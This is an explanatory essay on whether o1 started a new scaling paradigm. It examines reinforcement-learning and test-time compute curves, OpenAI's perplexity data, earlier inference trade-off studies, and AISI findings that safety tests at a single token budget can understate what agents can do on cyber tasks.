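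Two other developers used even less. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took about 10²³ operations, under 1% of its base model's pre-training, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took less than 0.01%. These figures are weak evidence of what o1 or o3 needed, because the Nvidia and Microsoft models first learned from examples of reasoning that other models had written, and so got part of their ability from reinforcement learning that other developers had already done.

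In 2025 the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶ operations in total. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning (RL) used a little over two orders of magnitude less. OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. Epoch AI concluded that at this pace RL compute would catch up with total training compute within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

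If compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes 20 months instead of about four. Ord reads o1's training panel as showing that each tenfold increase adds 16.5 points. A developer that had been gaining 16.5 points about every four months would have to wait 20 months for the next 16.5, unless it improved its methods.

Besides money, reinforcement learning needs difficult problems with answers that a program can check, and Epoch AI doubted that developers could find or write enough varied ones. Epoch AI was also unsure how well the training would carry over to subjects with less clear-cut answers than mathematics and coding. Developers may also have to run many experiments before the main training run, and nobody outside the companies knew what those cost.

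### Ord's millionfold argument

The prediction seems to have come true quickly for at least one company. When xAI launched its Grok 4 model in July 2025, it showed a chart suggesting that it had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. In November, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached this point but were probably close.

He based his strongest claim on that chart. By his estimate, developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute. Another millionfold increase in RL compute would multiply the total by roughly a million, or by half a million if RL and pre-training started out equal. He thought RL would need roughly a millionfold increase to produce a gain the size of a GPT generation.

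xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 processors. A run a million times larger would require replacing each of them with five data centres of the same size, Ord calculated, and would use five years of the world's electricity. He expected another tenfold or hundredfold increase to bring one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5, and thought that cheap scaling would end there.

The physical part of this argument is hard to dispute. No company can build a million data centres, and even a much better exchange rate would leave little room for many more tenfold increases. But the argument assumes that the training method stays the same. A method with twice the slope would need a thousandfold increase in compute instead of a millionfold one. Better algorithms can also make the same hardware go further without changing the slope. If effective compute for reinforcement learning grew 12-fold a year,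 the rate that Epoch AI's earlier estimates imply for training in general, it would grow a millionfold in under six years. Nobody has shown that reinforcement learning improves at that rate, so this calculation only indicates how much depends on methods.

Ord's calculation also doesn't account for how developers have divided their budgets among subjects. According to Epoch AI, much of the work since o1 and o3 has gone into applying reinforcement learning to new subjects, and less into pushing it as far as possible in mathematics and coding. A developer that starts on a new subject may again be at the early part of a curve, where improvement takes less compute. The AIME panel can't show gains in new subjects because it covers only mathematics.

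### Pre-training speeds up again

Ord's conclusion also depended on his claim that pre-training "had stalled" and that reinforcement learning had kept scaling going afterward. If reinforcement learning was now close to its limit too, the only way left to turn more compute into better performance would be longer thinking, which adds to the cost of every answer.

A year later, OpenAI published data directly relevant to this premise. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's internal record of log-perplexity, another name for pre-training loss. He proposed that developers use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards. OpenAI measures it on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which the company keeps out of training.

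overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Since the loss is an average of negative natural logarithms, a value of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of e^(−0.91), or 40%. GPT-3.5's figure corresponds to 37%. OpenAI reports that a model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further large changes between 0.68 and 0.70.

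Cotra and Denain, whose analysis for METR found the sevenfold acceleration, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models by release date. The loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

These figures support, at least in part, Ord's description of the period before he wrote. At 0.022 a year, three years of progress lower the loss by less than the single step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did. Pre-training progress had slowed but not stopped. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, argues that pre-training had merely become boring while reinforcement learning got the attention. But Ord's premise failed as a forecast within months. The change may have been under way when he published his essay in November 2025,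 since a model released in February 2026 must have finished pre-training some time earlier.

OpenAI's data don't show what caused the acceleration. Under a scaling law like the one Kaplan and colleagues found, the loss falls more slowly each year if compute grows at a steady rate, so steady growth wouldn't explain it. OpenAI may have increased its compute faster than before, found methods that use it better, or trained on text that more closely resembles the test material. Raschka mentions the proportion of code in the training text as one of the unglamorous choices that can bring gains, and a higher proportion would especially help on a test made of code.

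Better methods probably account for at least some of the gain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. But OpenAI plotted the loss against dates, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that chart, outsiders can't calculate how much compute the gain took, just as they couldn't with o1.

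The new data also don't measure how much the two o1 curves have improved. OpenAI says chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, so perplexity doesn't capture the benefit of longer thinking. The mathematical results that OpenAI links to a loss of 0.76 may well have needed reinforcement learning and a lot of thinking as well as better pre-training.

Still, the acceleration undermines Ord's conclusion that only longer thinking is left. A developer pays for pre-training once, as with reinforcement learning, and can spread the cost over every user. Pre-training also makes later reinforcement learning more productive, as it did in the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues. So a developer that has run out of cheap increases in reinforcement learning can still get more from the next increase by starting with a better base model.

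## Was this a new scaling paradigm?

People have been calling o1 the start of a new scaling paradigm since the day OpenAI announced it. The phrase covers four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. A model can trade thinking time for accuracy.
2. Reinforcement learning makes that trade work in a general language model.
3. The relation between compute and accuracy is a law that predicts results beyond its data.
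4. This kind of scaling can carry AI progress as pre-training did.

### Who claimed what

OpenAI made the first two claims in its announcement. It expected o1 and its successors to open up many new uses for AI in science, coding and mathematics, but didn't call the trend a law or predict how far it would continue.

OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who had earlier worked on poker programs, went further in a thread the same day, writing that o1 "opens up a new dimension for scaling" and that "We're no longer bottlenecked by pretraining". The forum post *Beware of the new scaling paradigm* quotes the thread as a warning.

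In Sequoia Capital's 2024 podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, the host compared the test-time chart to the scaling laws of pre-training. Brown agreed that the implications were profound and thought the ceiling for AI was "a lot higher than a lot of people have appreciated". Akkaya spoke of a "paradigm shift". But when the host asked what near-infinite compute would do, Lightman said they didn't yet know how thinking time scaled for really hard theorems, and Brown said that returns clearly diminish as a model thinks for longer.

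Outsiders were less careful. A week after the launch, the policy newsletter of CSET (2024), a Georgetown University think tank, said o1 had demonstrated "a similar scaling law for inference-time". A forum post written within minutes of the announcement, *Test-time compute scaling for OpenAI o1 is a huge deal*, said "the upper bound is… unbounded" and suggested letting the model run for 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Others thought OpenAI had removed one of the last hard barriers to artificial general intelligence.

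### Trading thinking for training before o1

For years, game programs had played better when given more time to think. In the interview, Noam Brown gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which took about 30 seconds per move. When it had to move immediately, it was noticeably worse than the best human players.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between training compute and test-time compute in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, a method that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Each snapshot played better when it searched more positions before a move, and its strength followed an S-curve as this test-time compute increased. Each tenfold increase in training compute could replace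 about a 15-fold increase in test-time compute, until the search had shrunk to a single position. This surprised Jones, who had expected test-time compute to be much cheaper. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later fitted a formula to one of these test-time curves and extrapolated it accurately.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, extended the idea to several techniques and kinds of model, including language models. As a rule of thumb, each technique saved about one order of magnitude of training compute but required one or two more orders of magnitude of inference compute. They thought combining techniques could increase the tradeoff to two or three orders of magnitude.

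Later data on language models fit that range. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares models trained with about 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, the model trained with less compute needed 1.6 million inference tokens, while the other needed 111,300. The difference is a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, though MIRI gives it as 1.4. This factor is close to Jones's 15, but the match is less close than it appears because a model trained with less compute usually also uses less compute per token.

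These rates affect Ord's estimate that a gain the size of a GPT generation would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. He assumed that a hundredfold increase in training is worth about 1,000 times more thinking, the middle of the 100 to 10,000 range that Villalobos and Atkinson's rule implies. Jones's rate gives 15², or 225. In Ord's estimate, RL compute grows as the square of thinking, so using 225 would lower the required increase from a millionfold to about 50,000-fold.

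Snell, Lee and colleagues came closest to OpenAI's result in August 2024, a month before o1, with *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They tested two ways of using extra compute with a version of Google's PaLM 2 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model either revised its own answers or used a search guided by a second model, which scored each step of a solution. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts, then picked the best method for each level. Revision tended to suit easier problems, where a first attempt was often nearly right, while harder ones could need fresh attempts or a search.

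Choosing the method based on each problem's difficulty matched the performance of the usual approach, which takes the best of many samples, with about a quarter of the compute. That figure leaves out the compute needed to estimate difficulty. On problems that the small model sometimes solved unaided, extra test-time compute could help it beat a model 14 times larger with the same total compute. On the hardest problems, extra test-time compute helped very little, and more pre-training worked better.

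### What o1 added

The idea of trading thinking time for accuracy was not new in September 2024. Researchers had already measured the tradeoff, but they lacked a general way to apply it in language models.

AlphaGo's search worked well for Go but not for poker. Methods that worked across subjects soon stopped improving results. For example, majority voting raised the score of Minerva, a Google model, on the MATH benchmark from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gains stopped before 100 samples, according to lecture slides from Stanford's reinforcement learning course CS224R (2026). Snell and colleagues had to fine-tune their models to revise and check answers, since even strong commercial models couldn't do either well. They expected future models to have these abilities from the start.

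o1 needed no separate reviser or search program that OpenAI has disclosed. According to Noam Brown, the team had long discussed how to make a model notice its mistakes and try other approaches, and then decided to let it think for longer, "at least as a baseline". The abilities appeared by themselves. Lightman recalled a newly trained model that beat all of the team's purpose-built systems on mathematics tests. In its chains of thought, it would stop when stuck, say that something was wrong and step back.

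The improvement from longer thinking is the best-supported part of the case that o1 was new, but the published evidence that it holds beyond math is less direct than the AIME curve. OpenAI reported that o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad academic test. On GPQA Diamond with one attempt, GPT-4o scored 59.5% in physics, 40.2% in chemistry and 61.6% in biology, while o1 scored 92.8%, 64.7% and 69.2%. These figures compare two models, so they don't show how o1's results in a subject like chemistry change when it thinks for longer. For some writing tasks, human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o.

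Noam Brown's explanation for the uneven gains was that thinking longer helps with problems such as Sudoku, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check, but doesn't help someone recall the capital of Bhutan. His account is consistent with a general method whose benefits differ greatly between subjects.

### Is it a scaling law?

A scaling law lets a developer predict how a larger run will perform before paying for it. To do that, it needs compute measured in real units, a fitted formula, a stated range and at least one tested forecast.

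The 2022 Chinchilla study, *An Empirical Analysis of Compute-Optimal Large Language Model Training*, meets this standard. DeepMind trained over 400 language models and concluded that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. It then tested the rule by training a model well outside the range of sizes it had studied. The new model used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and did better on a wide range of tasks.

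Jones's formula for Hex is simple enough to use by hand. For a board with n cells on each side and C operations of training compute, the rating of the best available player is about

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × n − 4,400

The formula applies between a lower plateau, where training has barely helped, and perfect play, which Jones assigns a rating of zero. Making the board one cell wider lowers the rating by 430 points, and recovering them takes about 7 times as much compute (10^(430/510)). Perfect play on a 9×9 board should take roughly 10¹⁶ operations. Jones also fitted the formula to small boards alone and used it to predict performance on larger ones. The prediction error shrank exponentially as more small boards went into the fit.

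| Work | Compute in real units | Fitted rule or formula | Stated range | Tested forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla study | Yes | Yes | 70 million to 16 billion parameters | Yes, a new 70-billion-parameter model |
| Jones | Yes | Yes | 3×3 to 9×9 boards | Yes, larger boards |
| o1 charts, September 2024 | No | No | A hundredfold, from the tick marks | No |
| o1 charts, February 2025 | No | No | A hundredfold, printed | No |

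By this standard, OpenAI published a trend rather than a scaling law. It may have had a scaling law internally, since a company planning to increase RL compute tenfold presumably has some idea of what to expect.

Others have since supplied parts of what was missing. The ScaleRL researchers forecast the second half of a long RL run, although its curve had already bent by then. For test-time compute, Roberts, Cho and colleagues fitted Train-to-Test scaling laws for choosing model size, training data and the number of repeated samples together, as described in a Snorkel AI talk write-up (2026). These laws cover repeated sampling, not the single longer chain of thought that o1's chart is about.

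No single slope would fit every subject anyway. McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at the budgets that evaluators usually allow with scores at much larger ones. Dividing each gain by the number of tenfold increases gives slopes in the same unit as o1's:

| Benchmark | Tokens per attempt | Average gain | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
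| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

o1's test-time panel has a slope of 30. The slopes in the table come from more difficult benchmarks and from the upper end of each curve, and the one for TerminalBench rests on a very short range. The FrontierMath sample has only 12 problems, and its gain varies widely between models. The scoring also favours larger budgets. A task counts as solved from the moment any submission is correct, so these curves can't fall even if the model later changes a right answer to a wrong one.

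In 2026, *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, still listed as an open question whether anyone can estimate performance at high budgets from runs with lower budgets, which an established scaling law would make possible.

### Runs of a hundred million tokens

The longest published curves come from agents, models that work through a task by running programs and reading the results. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported on hacking exercises AISI had run alongside the security company Irregular. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

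AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on attacks against two simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps to compromise. Performance rose with the logarithm of compute and showed no plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI expects recent models in particular to keep improving beyond 100 million. When McFadyen and colleagues later looked at five models on the 32-step network, three were still improving at 100 million tokens, but Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off because it was already completing most of the steps.

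A rising curve still leaves open whether the agent makes good use of its extra tokens. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, compared long runs with the simplest alternative, which is to start again from scratch many times and keep the best result. Suppose one group of n independent attempts competes with another group of m. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best of them all, so the first group wins with probability n/(n + m). Its odds are n to m, and on the Elo scale its advantage is

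400 × log₁₀(n / m)

Ten times as many attempts therefore gain exactly 400 points on any task with continuous scores. Jones had noticed the same pattern in Hex, where a player with twice the compute won about two-thirds of games, just as someone would by drawing twice as many random numbers and playing the highest. (These Elo points rank attempts against each other, so they aren't comparable with the 240 points per tenfold that o1's exam odds imply.)

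Liu and colleagues ran four commercial agents on 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster, with up to 100 million tokens a session. Several agents at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, which meant that building on earlier work beat starting over. Their gains then shrank, and at the largest budgets every agent gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase, averaged over all the problems. On one packing puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens between three sessions scored 264 points higher than using them in one long session, and 355 points higher than splitting them between ten short ones.

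A comparison by Liu and colleagues is a fair test of the forum post's 100,000-second run. It rated agents on a programming contest for up to 72 hours, or about 260,000 seconds. The agents stopped improving within a day, while strong human contestants kept improving for days, and the top ten overtook the agents. The top ten were presumably the contestants who finished best, which favours people whose scores kept rising. Even so, giving agents more time has not kept them improving indefinitely.

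Some long runs have produced major results. In November 2026, a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. It found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Two years earlier, Lightman had thought some of the great unsolved problems might need a thousand years of thinking.

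o1's chart shows how often one model solves a fixed set of problems at different levels of compute. The proof can't be added as another point, because a different and much stronger model, working inside a larger system, solved one problem once. Nobody has published how often the same system would have succeeded in one day, or how many other conjectures it would fail to settle in three days. The result is strong evidence that long runs can now be worth paying for, but a single result can't show how performance changes with compute.

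### More thinking or more work?

A more sceptical reading of the agents' curves is that long jobs take more tokens than short ones, just as they take a person more hours. That is different from using more tokens to improve accuracy on a fixed task.

Suppose that a model needs a million tokens for each hour that a task would take a person, and always succeeds if it has enough. On a benchmark with equal numbers of tasks that take a person 1, 10 and 100 hours, it would solve a third of them with a budget of 1 million tokens per task, two-thirds with 10 million and all of them with 100 million. Those scores form a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but they rise only because larger budgets let the model finish longer tasks, not because extra thought improves its answers.

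AISI's data suggest that much of the rise in its curves is of this kind. For each of 289 cybersecurity and software tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens. That token count grew as a power of the time a skilled person would take, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0 (1.0 is exact proportion). The 32-step network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI concludes that curves can keep rising smoothly because each larger budget lets models complete some longer tasks.

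Agents also adjust their effort to the task. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark for laying out electronic circuits, OpenAI's models made more tool calls on circuits with more components (rank correlation of about 0.67).

One way to tell the two apart is to compare the model's cost with a person's for the same job. If both grow together, the model is doing more work. If only the model's cost grows, the extra compute is improving accuracy on the same job. o1's chart is an example of the second case because the exam is the same throughout. o3's 1,024 attempts at each ARC-AGI puzzle are another. But some exam problems need longer solutions than others, so part of o1's climb may also come from having enough compute to finish the longer ones.

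Length doesn't explain everything about the agents either. AISI estimates how long a cyber task can be, in human time, before the best models' success rate drops below 80%. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens moved that limit from about 2 hours to about 14. If tokens were the only obstacle and models needed them in proportion to human time, 20 times the budget should have made the limit 20 times longer. The limit grew only about 7 times, which suggests that models also have problems with long tasks that more tokens can't fix.

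### Safety tests at a single budget

Whichever reading is right, a test that stops a model early can miss what it can do. Noam Brown made this argument in a June 2026 essay, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, and in a talk of the same title at the machine-learning conference ICML. He objects to benchmarks that report a single number, because they obscure trends in both capability and safety, and proposes plotting performance against compute instead. He also wants developers to update their preparedness frameworks to account for realistic heavy use. These policies set out which dangerous abilities developers test for and how they respond.

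Villalobos and Atkinson had already pointed out in 2023 that more capable versions of deployed models, using more inference, probably existed but weren't publicly available because of their cost. They noted that this mattered for safety evaluations.

In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds at 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. If the line between those points is straight on a logarithmic token scale, each tenfold increase in tokens adds 18 percentage points. If a developer had decided to add safeguards at 20%, the model would fall well short of that threshold in a test at 2 million tokens, but an attacker could reach it with about 14 million.

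That attacker wouldn't need to be rich. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testers spend more because they do many runs. At $10 a run, trying 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,550 per model.

Token budgets also affect how fast the field seems to be moving. For models released over the past year, AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is growing about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A fixed limit holds back the newest models most because they make the best use of extra compute.

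The best unit for the horizontal axis depends on the question. Tokens are easy to count, but a token from one model may cost far more than a token from another. Dollar cost shows who could afford an attack, and elapsed time shows how long defenders would have to notice it. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) measures dollar cost, including what the agents spent on paid search tools. It finds that larger budgets raised scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. On BOTS v1, which tests defensive work, Claude Opus 4.8 got most of its points for less than $0.80 per question, and further spending brought no meaningful improvement. If that difference holds more widely, tests at low budgets would underestimate attackers more than defenders, but two benchmarks are weak evidence for this.

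No lab can test every compute budget, so AISI is working on a minimum informative budget, the point beyond which more compute doesn't help a model solve harder tasks. It also recommends tracking the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the budget grows, this figure starts high because short runs rarely succeed, then falls, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. A tester who stops at the lowest point avoids waste but may still miss what a determined attacker could do by spending more.

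### Has it carried progress as pre-training did?

Test-time compute has grown since o1, from thousands of tokens on an exam problem to up to a billion on MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test that, according to AISI, requires models to rebuild existing software from scratch. But models have also improved a great deal at equal budgets, which extra thinking at the time of use can't explain. McFadyen and colleagues compared successive generations of models and found that newer ones solved more tasks on all six benchmarks, solved them more reliably on five, and used fewer tokens per solution on four.

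The same is true across developers. In *AnalogLayoutWorld*, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open model GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million.

Some people had expected thinking time to be one contributor among several. In *Late o1 thoughts*, Irpan (2024) reasoned that when several factors multiply each other's effect, it is best to spread effort among them. On this view, test-time compute was valuable because it gave developers another use for their hardware. OpenAI's pre-training has accelerated since early 2026, which fits this view much better than the idea that thinking would replace training. Noam Brown's remark about pre-training holds up only if he meant that developers had gained a second way to improve models, not that pre-training had stopped mattering.

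Test-time compute may also have driven progress in a way that neither panel of OpenAI's chart shows. In a comment on the 2025 forum post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that the main purpose of a model like o1 is to produce training data for its successor. Once o1 has found a correct solution, a developer can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on what is left. Gwern wrote that computers would have solved chess in the 1960s if search alone were enough, and he cited Jones's curves as evidence that search raises a score immediately but "asymptotes hard", after which only a better model helps.

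AlphaZero had already worked this way. Its search found better moves than the network alone did, the network learned from them, and the next search started from a stronger network. If reasoning models improve by the same loop, much of the compute spent on thinking is part of training, and customers see its effect as a better model at the same price. Developers don't publish how much of their training data comes from their own models' long reasoning, so outsiders can't tell how much of the progress since o1 came from this loop.
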